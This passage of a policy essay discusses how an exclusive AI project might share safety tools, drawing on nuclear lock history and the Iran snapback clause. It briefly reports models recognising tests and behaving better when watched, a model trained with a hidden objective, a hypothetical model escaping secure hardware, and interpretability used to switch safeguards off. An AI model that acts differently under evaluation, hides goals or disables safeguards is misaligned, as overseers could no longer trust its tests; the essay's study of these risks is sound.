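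That December a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech, and the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this was possible. Both countries plainly gained from preventing an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. The paper takes the case from political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), which studies when countries help their rivals with nuclear safety and security.

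Later decisions were more mixed:

| Country | What the United States shared | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | The idea and basic design of PALs | Details of its warheads |
| France, 1970s | Hints about whether French designs were on the right track | Its own designs |
| Russia, 1990s | Secure containers and rail wagons for warheads, and joint work on guarding nuclear material | Details of its warheads |
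| China, 1990s | Talks and demonstrations on guarding nuclear material | PALs |
| Pakistan, from 2001 | About $100 million of equipment and training, including helicopters and night-vision goggles | PALs |

By the 1990s PALs were much harder to explain without also revealing a good deal about the bomb. Designers had built them deep into the warhead, where they could scramble the information needed to fire it or disable the weapon if someone tampered with it. The Clinton administration turned down China's request for this reason. With France, American scientists had avoided the problem by listening to the French describe their own work and telling them when they were going wrong. This method takes longer than handing over a blueprint, and it requires the recipient to disclose its designs, which China would almost certainly not have done.

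Personal contacts also mattered. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that the United States and China were eager to work together after the political opening of the early 1970s. As director of Los Alamos, he helped start exchanges with Russian weapons scientists in 1992, and the laboratories began a smaller programme with China two years later. That programme collapsed around 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Officials have still not rebuilt the relationship. According to NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, strategic competition has derailed official cooperation, although experts from the two countries met near Beijing in July 2026.

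Pakistan had its own reason to refuse American locks, because it feared they would contain a hidden "kill switch". A recipient can't rule this out for a sealed device, and a supplier that opens the device for inspection reveals how it works. The Soviet Union avoided this problem because it received the idea and built its own locks. Pakistan later said it had also developed its own.

American lawyers also worried that supplying PALs would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids helping countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers to acquire nuclear weapons. Supplying the locks would have looked like acceptance of Pakistan's arsenal as well. If Pakistan normally stored its warheads apart from its missiles, good locks might have led it to keep complete weapons ready to fire. That could have made the arsenal as a whole more dangerous, even though each weapon would have been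 safer. Safety tools for AI could have the same effect if a developer with a new monitoring system released a model it would otherwise have held back.

### Inspect and Petri

Anyone can already download some of the main tools for testing AI. UK AISI's *Inspect* is a free framework for building and running evaluations. A tester supplies a set of questions or tasks, chooses how the model will attempt them, such as with a web browser or with several tries, and adds a scorer that marks the results. The same test runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, or on an open-weight model on the tester's own computer.

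The British institute released Inspect in May 2024. A companion collection now has more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* adds guidance on the infrastructure around a test, such as isolating a model that runs untrusted code and logging every request. METR has built its evaluation platform on Inspect, and other governments use it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had already run tens of thousands of test samples on its own framework when it announced in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that it would retire that framework after a three-month trial of the British one. A newcomer with no framework of its own would have even more reason to adopt existing software.

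Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests AI models for bad behaviour rather than ability. One AI model, the auditor, plays the users and software that the tested model would encounter in real use, and steers it into awkward situations. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for deception, flattery, help with harmful requests and other faults. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research, and lists it among the extensions to Inspect.

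*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic transferred Petri to an independent non-profit organisation in May 2026. Anthropic wanted competitors to regard the results as neutral. An exclusive project would have the same difficulty, because newcomers would be using its tests to show that they deserved to compete with it. It would probably need to transfer its tests to an independent organisation too.

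### What each kind of safety work gives away

Bucknall and colleagues assess four risks of cooperation between rivals. Cooperation might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. They find that the easiest areas for cooperation are protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, and verification methods, such as a way to confirm how much computing power a training run used. They consider shared infrastructure and evaluations harder.

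These categories are broad, and an exclusive project would have to divide them further. Inspect counts as infrastructure, but Bucknall and colleagues regard it as low-risk because an empty testing framework reveals very little. The test questions added to it may reveal a lot.

| Safety work | What else it could give a recipient | How a project might share it |
|---|---|---|
| Security standards and incident reports | Weak points in existing defences | Publish, without details that would help an attacker |
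| Evaluation software | Faster research, and a ready-made place to train models | Publish |
| Interpretability methods (ways of examining what happens inside a model) | Ways to remove a model's safeguards | Give to vetted developers |
| Safety training methods | More capable or more useful models | Share late, after testing their effect on capability |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Expert knowledge about weapons, and a target to train towards | Let inspectors run them without releasing the questions |

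Even the first row needs some care during an exclusive phase. Bucknall and colleagues consider protocols safe mainly because protocols record what all sides already know, but the exclusive project would know things that nobody else did. If it reported that a model had escaped from a particular kind of secure computer, outsiders would learn that such an escape was possible and roughly how capable the secret model was. The project could still describe the failed defence and the repair without revealing how the model found the weakness.

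Evaluation software can speed up ordinary research, since developers need to measure progress of any kind. Developers can also use a test for training by rewarding a model each time it passes. Sharing another framework adds little risk when several good ones are already public.

Interpretability research more clearly has both protective and harmful uses. A researcher who finds the internal activity that makes a model refuse harmful requests can use it to check that the safeguard works or to switch the safeguard off. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey of the field, acknowledges that interpretability tools could help make models better at deception. These methods would be especially useful to someone who had stolen a model's weights.

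Training methods are the hardest safety tools to separate from capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began largely as a way to make AI do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. Developers adopted the method because customers liked the results. Such methods can also serve an owner with bad aims. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns of deliberate misuse but opposes stopping the research, arguing that models without safeguards would do more harm.

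Tests for dangerous capabilities can reveal secrets from other fields, such as which steps in making a weapon are hardest. Some also include techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues cite the prompt "think step by step", which improved results on many tasks and later became a normal part of how some models work. They point to early experiments with secure test environments that keep the questions private. A developer could then learn its model's result without learning how to improve a bioweapons test or a bioweapon.

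### How much rivals are willing to share

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a more cautious lesson from the PAL case. It suggests that the United States may do better to avoid technical cooperation with China and discuss risk-management protocols or incident reporting instead. This would protect American methods, but a newcomer that received only protocols would know what they required but not how to achieve it. RAND also notes that earlier contact between experts can make later cooperation possible, which is an argument for including some technical work from the start.

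Verification tools may be the best candidate for sharing first. Newcomers would have to submit to inspection anyway, and they would trust the equipment more if they had helped design it. Bucknall and colleagues recognise that a partner could plant a weakness and later use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing the tools in public and paying rewards to people who find flaws. Public development would also answer Pakistan's worry about kill switches, at least for software, because the recipient could read the code and build its own copy.

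There is already some common ground. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) calls research on managing AI's risks an "area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. But agreeing on research topics requires little of a company, and the exception for intellectual property would cover much of what an exclusive project had learned.

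### Secrecy and its cost to safety research

Under the MAGIC proposal, the project would vet all its research before sharing it, in case a safety method also made large models stronger. The project could test for this by applying the method to one of its largest models and measuring whether the model's abilities improved. If they did, the project could hold the method back or lower the compute limit before releasing it. The test would not detect a use that nobody had thought of.

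Vetting also slows safety research. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that centralising and suppressing it could be inefficient, and that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress. In some versions of their plan, outside researchers could borrow computing power from MAGIC through a remote "compute bank", which would monitor how they used it. They could study how models work internally or try to prove that a system stays within set bounds. This would let newcomers gain experience without owning a large data centre.

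Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a member of METR's staff, argues instead for publishing nearly all AI research, as Plan A would require. METR had just spent months assessing the risk of losing control of AI at four leading companies. It had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a specific risk, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner about "any doors that might be unlocked".

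The companies could also remove information from the published report. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss everything that had gone into it, and one employee who tested a company's defences from the inside had to keep the work secret from his manager. When METR could talk to more people, they raised many points that METR had missed. With open research, outside scientists could follow up anything that looked odd. Competitors' staff, who know the most about how such models work, could spot a violation without waiting for an auditor to ask the right question.

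The blog concedes that full openness would destroy very valuable intellectual property and give up much of the American lead over China. Full openness could also end an exclusive project's monopoly early by revealing its methods to everyone.

As a reasonable compromise, newly licensed developers working below the project's level could first open their research to one another and to inspectors, while the project opened its own only to inspectors. The developers would then have informed critics without receiving the project's most advanced methods. Good ideas would still spread among the developers, so officials would have to adjust any compute limit more often.

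### Would the tools work on a newcomer's model?

A safety tool may depend on the model researchers built it for. Many interpretability tools, for instance, look for a pattern of activity inside one model, such as a pattern that distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. Another model will represent the same thing differently.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested whether a mathematical map between two models could transfer such a tool from one to the other. They tried 110 pairs of models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Success depended on the text they used to make the map. When they used ordinary questions, the transferred tool for recognising correct answers achieved 16 per cent of the improvement that the second model's own tool gave on one set of questions, and 77 per cent on another. When they added examples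 like those the tool would have to judge, these figures rose to 88 and 98 per cent. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), an earlier study of much smaller models, also found that tools transferred reasonably well for most subjects but needed retraining for computer code and for recognising languages.

These results are encouraging, but a project couldn't just send its tools to a newcomer. Transferring them requires running the same text through both models and recording what happens inside each, so either the project or the newcomer would have to expose its model unless inspectors did the work. Armstrong and colleagues could check each transferred tool against one made for the second model, but a newcomer might not have such a tool. All their models also had broadly similar designs, whereas the project might have moved to a quite different one.

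Petri avoids some of these problems because it only exchanges text with a model. But capable models often recognise a test and behave better during it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) addresses this with more detailed scenarios and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite anything implausible. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47 per cent in how often Claude models' output described the situation as a test. Most other models also improved, but the effect was strongest in recent Claude models. However, some models no longer noticed the subtler opportunities to misbehave, so they seemed to behave well only because they had missed them.

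A newcomer would therefore need to adapt even a text-based test to its own model and read many of the transcripts. It might also need a strong auditor, because an old one may be unable to fool a much better model. The project could provide one over the internet, but that would give newcomers the use of a fairly advanced model at the same time as the safety tools.

### A sample transfer sequence

The steps below use the time horizons from the earlier example, in which outsiders started with a limit of 30 hours. The details are again illustrative.

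| The project hands over | The recipient must show | This unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Security standards and edited incident reports | It protects a set of dummy weights from hired intruders for six months | Access to a strong auditor model |
| Evaluation software, the auditor and a set of practice models | It can tell sound practice models from those with planted faults | Training up to 120 hours, while others stay at 30 |
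| Interpretability tools made for the project's older models | It adapts them to its own model and finds behaviour that inspectors have secretly trained into a copy | The project's safety training methods |
| Safety training methods | Independent reviewers accept a safety case for a model trained with them | Training up to 480 hours |

Some of the practice models would need to be sound, or a recipient could pass by calling every model faulty. Suppose there are 20 models, half of them faulty, and the pass mark is 16 correct. Someone guessing at random would pass only about once in 170 attempts. But a recipient that scored exactly 16 might have a true success rate from 56 to 94 per cent. With 100 models and 80 correct answers, the range would narrow to 71 to 87 per cent, which is a better basis for letting a developer train a dangerous model.

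In 2025, Anthropic tried an exercise much like the third step. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams tried to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send the model messages failed. A recipient should therefore have full access to the model it examines, as it would with its own. Inspectors would also have to vary the planted behaviour, since a team that knows what sort of fault to expect will find it more easily.

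The project shares safety training methods last because it can't take them back and because they are the most likely to increase capability. Inspectors should measure the recipient's model before and after the recipient applies them. If a method raises a model from 100 hours to 150, the model exceeds the 120-hour limit, even though the developer adopted the method for safety.

An independent body should run the auditor model, because a newcomer would be reluctant to let the exclusive project see every conversation with the newcomer's unreleased system. The independent body should also publish what passing each step means. Otherwise, a developer could advertise its access to the project's safety tools as an endorsement of its products, much as supplying American locks to Pakistan would have seemed to endorse Pakistan's weapons.

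The developers that fail to meet conditions like these are the ones that most need help. A developer that can't recognise a faulty model should not receive a higher limit, but taking away its security standards and evaluation software would make its existing models less safe. The project should let it keep both, train it, and let it try again with new practice models.

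## The Iran nuclear deal: restoring restrictions by snapback

Taking a higher limit away from a developer is harder than refusing to grant it after failed tests, especially if a powerful government wants the developer to carry on. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran addressed much the same problem with a "snapback" clause, under which sanctions that the UN Security Council had lifted would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

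Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The other parties to the deal were Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the deal and set the terms on which six earlier resolutions against Iran could come back into force.

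### Thirty days and a reversed vote

A government with a complaint first took it to a joint commission of the participants, which had 15 days to settle it. An unresolved complaint then went to foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board or both for another 15 days, and the commission had up to five more to consider the board's opinion. A government that was still dissatisfied could notify the Security Council, without the agreement of any court or inspector, that it believed another participant was in "significant non-performance" of its commitments.

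Within 30 days of the notice, the Council had to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. Unless the Council adopted it, the old sanctions resolutions would apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day. The complaining government could stop the process by reporting that the parties had resolved the issue.

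The wording of the motion mattered because a Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and any of the five permanent members can veto it.

| What happens in the Council | Ordinary vote to restore sanctions | Vote under Resolution 2231 to keep them lifted |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent member votes against | Sanctions stay lifted | Sanctions return |
| Fewer than nine members vote in favour | Sanctions stay lifted | Sanctions return |

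Under an ordinary vote, Russia or China could have used a veto to protect Iran whatever it had done, leaving Western governments no reliable way to restore the sanctions they were giving up. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025) notes that the negotiators designed the mechanism to prevent this. With the reversed vote, Britain, France and the United States could each bring the sanctions back alone.

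The power to restore sanctions was due to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. Resolution 2231 would then expire and the Council would drop the subject, unless the sanctions had already returned. Iran also stated in advance that it would treat their return as grounds to stop keeping its commitments, so governments could probably use the clause only once.

### The American attempt in 2020

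President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. In August 2020, after the Council refused to extend an arms embargo on Iran, his administration gave notice of snapback even though the United States had left the deal. It argued that the resolution named the United States as a participant, and that leaving a non-binding political deal could not cancel a right under a binding resolution.

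Thirteen of the other 14 Security Council members rejected the US notice, mostly because they thought a country that had left the deal was no longer a participant. The Council's presidents declined to act on the notice, and no member called the vote. If the notice was valid, the sanctions should have returned without a vote, and the United States announced in September 2020 that they had. Almost every other government ignored the announcement, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

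The opponents disputed the notice because they could not have won a vote. The United States would have vetoed any resolution to keep the sanctions lifted.

### The European notice of August 2025

Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, a year after the United States withdrew. Britain, France and Germany, known as the E3, started the dispute process in January 2020 but waited more than five years to give notice. They spent part of that time negotiating, and blame Iran for rejecting two compromise texts in 2022. They also had reason to wait, because giving notice would probably end what was left of the deal.

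With the resolution due to expire in October 2025, the three governments offered in July to extend it, including its snapback clause, for a limited time. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom* (2025), the extension required Iran to resume negotiations, meet its obligations to IAEA inspectors and address concerns about its highly enriched uranium. A letter from the E3 (2025) gave Iran until the end of August. Iran did not meet the conditions, and the three governments gave notice on 28 August.

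Iran replied that Britain, France and Germany had no legal standing to trigger the snapback, and Russia and China agreed. On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members voted in favour, nine voted against and two abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that the British delegate argued the resolution required only a notice from a participant. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which lost by the same margin. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports that France had asked Iran to disclose the location of 450 kilograms of enriched uranium, and that Slovenia wanted any extension to include precise conditions. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New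 York time.

### A year of disputed sanctions

The day before, Russia's delegate had told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Russia and China maintain that all of Resolution 2231 expired on schedule three weeks later. The E3 and their supporters answer that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions lapsed, according to Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work. The UN's staff side with the E3 and have put the sanctions list back on the UN website.

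Snapback also revived a committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to investigate breaches, but neither has worked properly. The Secretary-General proposed experts, but the Council never approved them. The National (2026) reported in August that a dispute over who should chair the committee had helped to hold up much of the Council's other business for eight months. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* describes how members had to vote in June 2026 on whether they could meet to discuss the committee. They agreed to meet by 11 votes to two, with two abstentions.

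On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. New penalties were unlikely because Russia and China could veto them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The next day, Kossaify (2026) reported in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* that the two countries had again blocked the UN sanctions committee's work. On 17 September they vetoed an American proposal to extend the expert panel's mandate, though 11 members had voted for it. France suggested that Western governments might set up their own monitoring team, as they had after Russia ended the UN's monitoring of North Korea, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Massoud (2026) reports in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* that by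 October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions.

The 2015 negotiators designed the vote on restoring sanctions so that a veto could not block it, but Russia and China could still block the ordinary decisions needed to enforce them. Governments that recognise the sanctions, including Western ones, can enforce them at home, but this does little to stop trade between Iran and countries that reject them. VOA quoted an American ambassador accusing Russia of breaching the restored resolutions by buying Iranian missiles and by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026.

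### What the sanctions could not restore

Snapback brought back legal measures, including a freeze on Iranian assets abroad, an arms embargo, penalties for developing ballistic missiles and a ban on enriching uranium. It did not undo what Iran had built and learned since 2019. The E3's notice, in *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général* (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward, 2025), compares the deal's limits with two IAEA reports:

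| | Limit in the deal | Report of November 2019 | Report of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | 300 kg | 372.3 kg | 8,413.3 kg |
| Highest enrichment | 3.67% | 4.5% | 60% |
| Uranium enriched up to 60% | None | None | 408.6 kg |
| Heavy water | 130 tonnes | Slightly over the limit | Unknown; the IAEA had lost track more than four years earlier |

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. At 60 per cent, this would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, so Iran had enough for about ten if it enriched the material further. Enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes more than nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90 per cent, the level weapons designers prefer.

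Nobody outside Iran can now confirm where that uranium is. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says it probably survived the strikes. In September 2026 the IAEA could not establish the stockpile's size, composition or location, and its director general was still pressing for access in late October, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Snapback may have made this worse, because Iran responded by declaring void the inspection agreement it had signed in Cairo weeks earlier. But inspectors had lost track of Iran's centrifuge production well before the bombing.

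Iranian engineers also gained years of experience with advanced centrifuges, including the IR-6, which they used to enrich uranium to 60 per cent at the underground Fordow plant. Iranian officials say that enrichment has stopped because the plants were damaged. If so, the bombing, rather than the sanctions, stopped it, and the engineers still know how to restart it.

### A draft clause for AI

An exclusive AI project could attach a snapback clause to each stage of opening. The draft clause below uses the earlier example, in which licensed developers may train models with a time horizon of up to 120 hours while the limit for everyone else stays at 30. The details are illustrative.

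| Part | Resolution 2231 | AI clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A participant believes that another has seriously broken its commitments | Inspectors find a model above its limit, or a developer refuses a test |
| Who may invoke it | Any participating state | The chief inspector must; after three days, any member government may do so on the same finding |
| Default outcome | All the old sanctions return | The developer goes back to the previous limit unless two-thirds of the votes are for keeping the higher one |
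| Speed | About 35 days of dispute procedure, then 30 days | Immediate suspension, then 14 days |
| Existing contracts | No retroactive effect, if the business also complies with the old resolutions | Customers get a refund and an older model; no contract keeps the suspended model running |
| Expiry | Ten years after the deal took effect | One year after members open the next stage, but never during an open case |

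The trigger has to allow for measurement error. With an error of up to 2.3 times in either direction, inspectors could be confident that a model was over the 120-hour limit only if they measured more than 276 hours. A model measured at 200 hours could be well over or well under the limit. A developer could use this uncertainty to hide a real breach, so refusing further tests should also count as a trigger. The clause would also need a separate trigger for cases in which every developer obeys the limit but the limit is too high. A serious incident caused by an ability that the tests had missed could then lower the limit for all developers.

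Requiring a finding by inspectors would prevent a government from using the clause just to damage a competitor. But the body that makes the finding must not be able to delay reporting it. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations in June 2025 but twice put off reporting this to the Security Council, according to the UK government (2026) page on the board's September meeting. The process took 15 months in all. The chief inspector should therefore be required to give notice, and member governments should be able to do so if the inspector doesn't. To avoid a repeat of the 2020 dispute, the treaty should require a register of members from which a country is removed on the day it announces its withdrawal. Membership on the register would be much harder to dispute than whether each government had kept its promises.

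The two-thirds rule reverses the burden, as Resolution 2231 did, but without giving any country a formal veto. Weighted votes could still create a veto in practice. If the United States held 52 per cent, as in Forethought's draft treaty, the other members could not reach two-thirds without it. It could close down any foreign developer that inspectors had found in breach, however small the breach, while other countries would need about 70 per cent of their combined votes to close down an American one. Capping each member's share of this particular vote at, say, 20 per cent would be fairer, though the United States would be unlikely to accept it.

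The Iran deal's 65-day timetable would be far too slow for AI. At the tenfold annual growth that METR measured, a developer that kept working could increase its models' time horizon by about half in 65 days, and by about 9 per cent in 14 days. Suspending training and use on the first day would prevent even the smaller gain. If the finding proved mistaken, a two-week suspension would cost the developer less than a long closure but would still lose it money, so the treaty should compensate developers that are wrongly suspended.

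A generous clause could do the most harm if it covered contracts. If existing contracts were exempt, developers would sign ten-year agreements as soon as a stage opened, and a return to the old limit would affect almost nobody. Customers still need some protection, since a hospital, for example, may have built its systems around the suspended model. The hospital could usually tolerate moving to an older model that met the old limit, provided the developer had kept one ready.

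Because the Iranian clause had an expiry date, the E3 had to use it before that date or lose it, and Russia and China gained a second argument against it three weeks later. If expiry depends instead on opening the next stage, nobody has to act by a fixed date. After the extra year, a breach could send a developer back one stage but not two. Members could keep the clause indefinitely by never opening the next stage, but this should worry law-abiding developers less than an unpredictable renewal vote.

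A seventh part should cover enforcement. The inspectors, their budget and their right of entry should be in place before any snapback notice and continue after it without a new vote. Otherwise, a government that loses the dispute over snapback could stop the inspections by refusing to appoint anyone.

### A licensed model at 300 hours

Suppose inspectors measure the time horizon of an American developer's new model at 300 hours. Even if they have overestimated it by a factor of 2.3, the true horizon is about 130 hours, which is still over the limit. The chief inspector gives notice that day. The company has to stop training the model and using it in its own research, and its customers move to an older model.

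The American government wants to keep the opening. It argues that the test tasks resembled the company's training data and that the model earns billions of dollars abroad. An independent panel repeats the test with new tasks and gets 290 hours. On day 14 the members vote on keeping the higher limit, and 58 per cent of the votes are in favour. This is short of the required two-thirds, so the company goes back to the old limit of 30 hours. If restoring the old limit had required two-thirds instead, that motion would have failed with 42 per cent, and the higher limit would have stayed.

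Washington then declares that the notice was invalid, much as Moscow did in 2025. The treaty could give the panel the final decision on such objections, but the company's data centres are in the United States, and the panel can't enforce its decisions there. The American government showed in June 2026 that it could cut off a hosted model within hours, but in this case it doesn't want to.

The other members could still refuse the company chips, chip-making equipment, foreign data-centre space and access to the exclusive project's models. As with India's reactor fuel after 1974, this leverage applies only to what the company still needs. It would probably be enough against a developer in a small country. Against the United States, which designs most advanced AI chips, the outcome would depend on whether the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and other suppliers were willing to endure a long dispute.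 The reversed vote would at least give them a legal basis for sanctions without first having to assemble a majority.

### Deterrence and the rush to build

A developer will compare what it gains by crossing the line with the extra risk of losing its higher limit. If crossing is worth *G*, losing the limit costs *L*, and the chance of losing it is *p* for a developer that crosses and *q* for one that complies, then the clause deters when:

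(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *G*

Suppose a developer would gain $5 billion (*G*) by crossing the limit and lose $20 billion (*L*) if snapback occurred. If the chance of snapback is 80 per cent after a breach and 10 per cent otherwise, crossing adds an expected loss of $14 billion, which exceeds the gain, so the developer should comply. If politics or other companies' accidents raise the chance to 60 per cent even for a developer that complies, crossing adds an expected loss of only $4 billion, and the developer does better by crossing. Making snapback more likely for developers that comply can therefore weaken it as a deterrent.

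The IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within the deal's limits when the United States left in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, which did more economic damage than the UN's. China's delegate argued in 2025 that this had left Iran with no choice but to scale back its compliance, though nothing obliged Iran to enrich to 60 per cent. Still, the threat of UN sanctions was certainly weaker once Iran had lost most of the benefits of the deal. An AI treaty should compensate compliant developers when it lowers the limit for everyone, so that they lose less by complying.

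Governments also have to be willing to impose the penalty. The E3 held back for years partly because snapback would end the remaining cooperation. When a developer goes back to a lower limit, the AI clause should leave inspections, security standards and testing software in place and let the developer apply again later. A smaller penalty that inspectors impose for every violation would probably deter more than a drastic one that governments hold back for five years.

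Developers who expect a closure may build as much as they can beforehand. There is little evidence that Iran was racing specifically against snapback. It started enriching uranium to 60 per cent in April 2021, days after an explosion damaged its plant at Natanz, and used its growing stock as leverage in negotiations. Still, the stock it had by 2025 was valuable whether or not sanctions returned, and an AI developer could likewise expect a finished model to stay valuable after a closure.

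Immediate suspension would remove the most obvious chance to rush. A developer 60 days into a 100-day training run could finish it within Iran's 65-day timetable, but not under the AI clause. Applying the restored limit to finished models as well would remove most of the remaining reward for rushing. Developers could still hurry to publish weights or move them abroad, so licences should forbid both for models above the old limit while the clause is in force. With those rules, the clause's deterrent effect seems to outweigh the rush it might provoke. If developers could keep or publish whatever they finished before the notice, the clause might do more harm than good.

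## Could a premature opening be reversed?

A snapback clause can restore a rule, but by then the rule may no longer be able to control the technology. If inspectors found, a year after a stage opened, that the new models were far more dangerous than anyone had thought, governments would have six different things to take back.

| What they opened | Who could recall it | How fast | What would remain |
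|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Whoever runs the model | Hours | Answers and code that customers saved |
| Licences to develop | Inspectors, if the developer's government cooperates | Days | Finished models, staff and methods |
| Chips | Governments where the chips are, or whoever can switch them off remotely | Days with working locks, otherwise months or years | Smuggled and hidden chips |
| Weights | The holder, if it has made no copies; nobody after publication | Days or never | Every copy |
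| Published methods | Nobody | Never | Everything |
| Trained people | Nobody, though governments can restrict their work | Months | What they know |

### What recall leaves behind

Hosted access is the easiest kind to end, but even then customers would keep the answers they had saved. Developers commonly use distillation to produce training data, as Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee, so a customer could keep training on a year's worth of those answers after losing access. The project could only estimate from its logs how much each customer had taken.

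Weights are much harder to take back because, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes, anyone who has them can copy them instantly. Governments could still make the copies harder to use. A very large model needs many advanced chips to run at a useful speed, so control over chips gives some control over stolen weights. But it gives almost no control over a small model distilled from the large one, because the small model may run on an ordinary computer.

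A project can keep weights on a few secured servers, but RAND notes that algorithmic insights also exist in documents, messages and people's heads. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a frontier company may still be able to keep some innovations to itself, because they depend on secret methods, its own data or its particular mix of models and hardware. Publishing those innovations would permanently end that protection.

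Restoring a limit on computing power would not stop outsiders from improving what the project had published. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing power each innovation took to develop. The computing power needed for the more demanding innovations doubled every year, but he concluded that limits on computing power alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic research much.

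Chips at least have a physical location, but Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that they are a permanent chokepoint. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) quotes an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If those chips were all as fast as an H100 and could be connected, they could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about 65 days, though they are probably scattered among many buyers.

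### Could the knowledge lapse?

*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) calls it largely wrong to say, as people often do, that nobody can uninvent the atomic bomb. Textbook physics will not vanish, but building a bomb also takes tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people acquire by doing and can't fully write down, like the ability to ride a bicycle. If the last designers died without training successors, anyone who wanted a bomb would have to relearn much of that skill.

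The evidence is mostly historical, and MacKenzie (1996) reprints it in full in *Knowing Machines*. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, in 1942, had room for 43 people. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, because turning the theory into a weapon had raised one practical problem after another. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Iraq bought vacuum furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies, but in 1991, after some fifteen years, it still had no bomb, partly because it lacked skilled staff.

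These comparisons are imperfect, because both countries also had to produce their own uranium or plutonium, and Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept several objections to their argument. Anyone who tried again would know from the start that a bomb was possible. Nuclear power stations and makers of armour-piercing explosives would preserve related skills, and a group content with a crude device might avoid most of the work.

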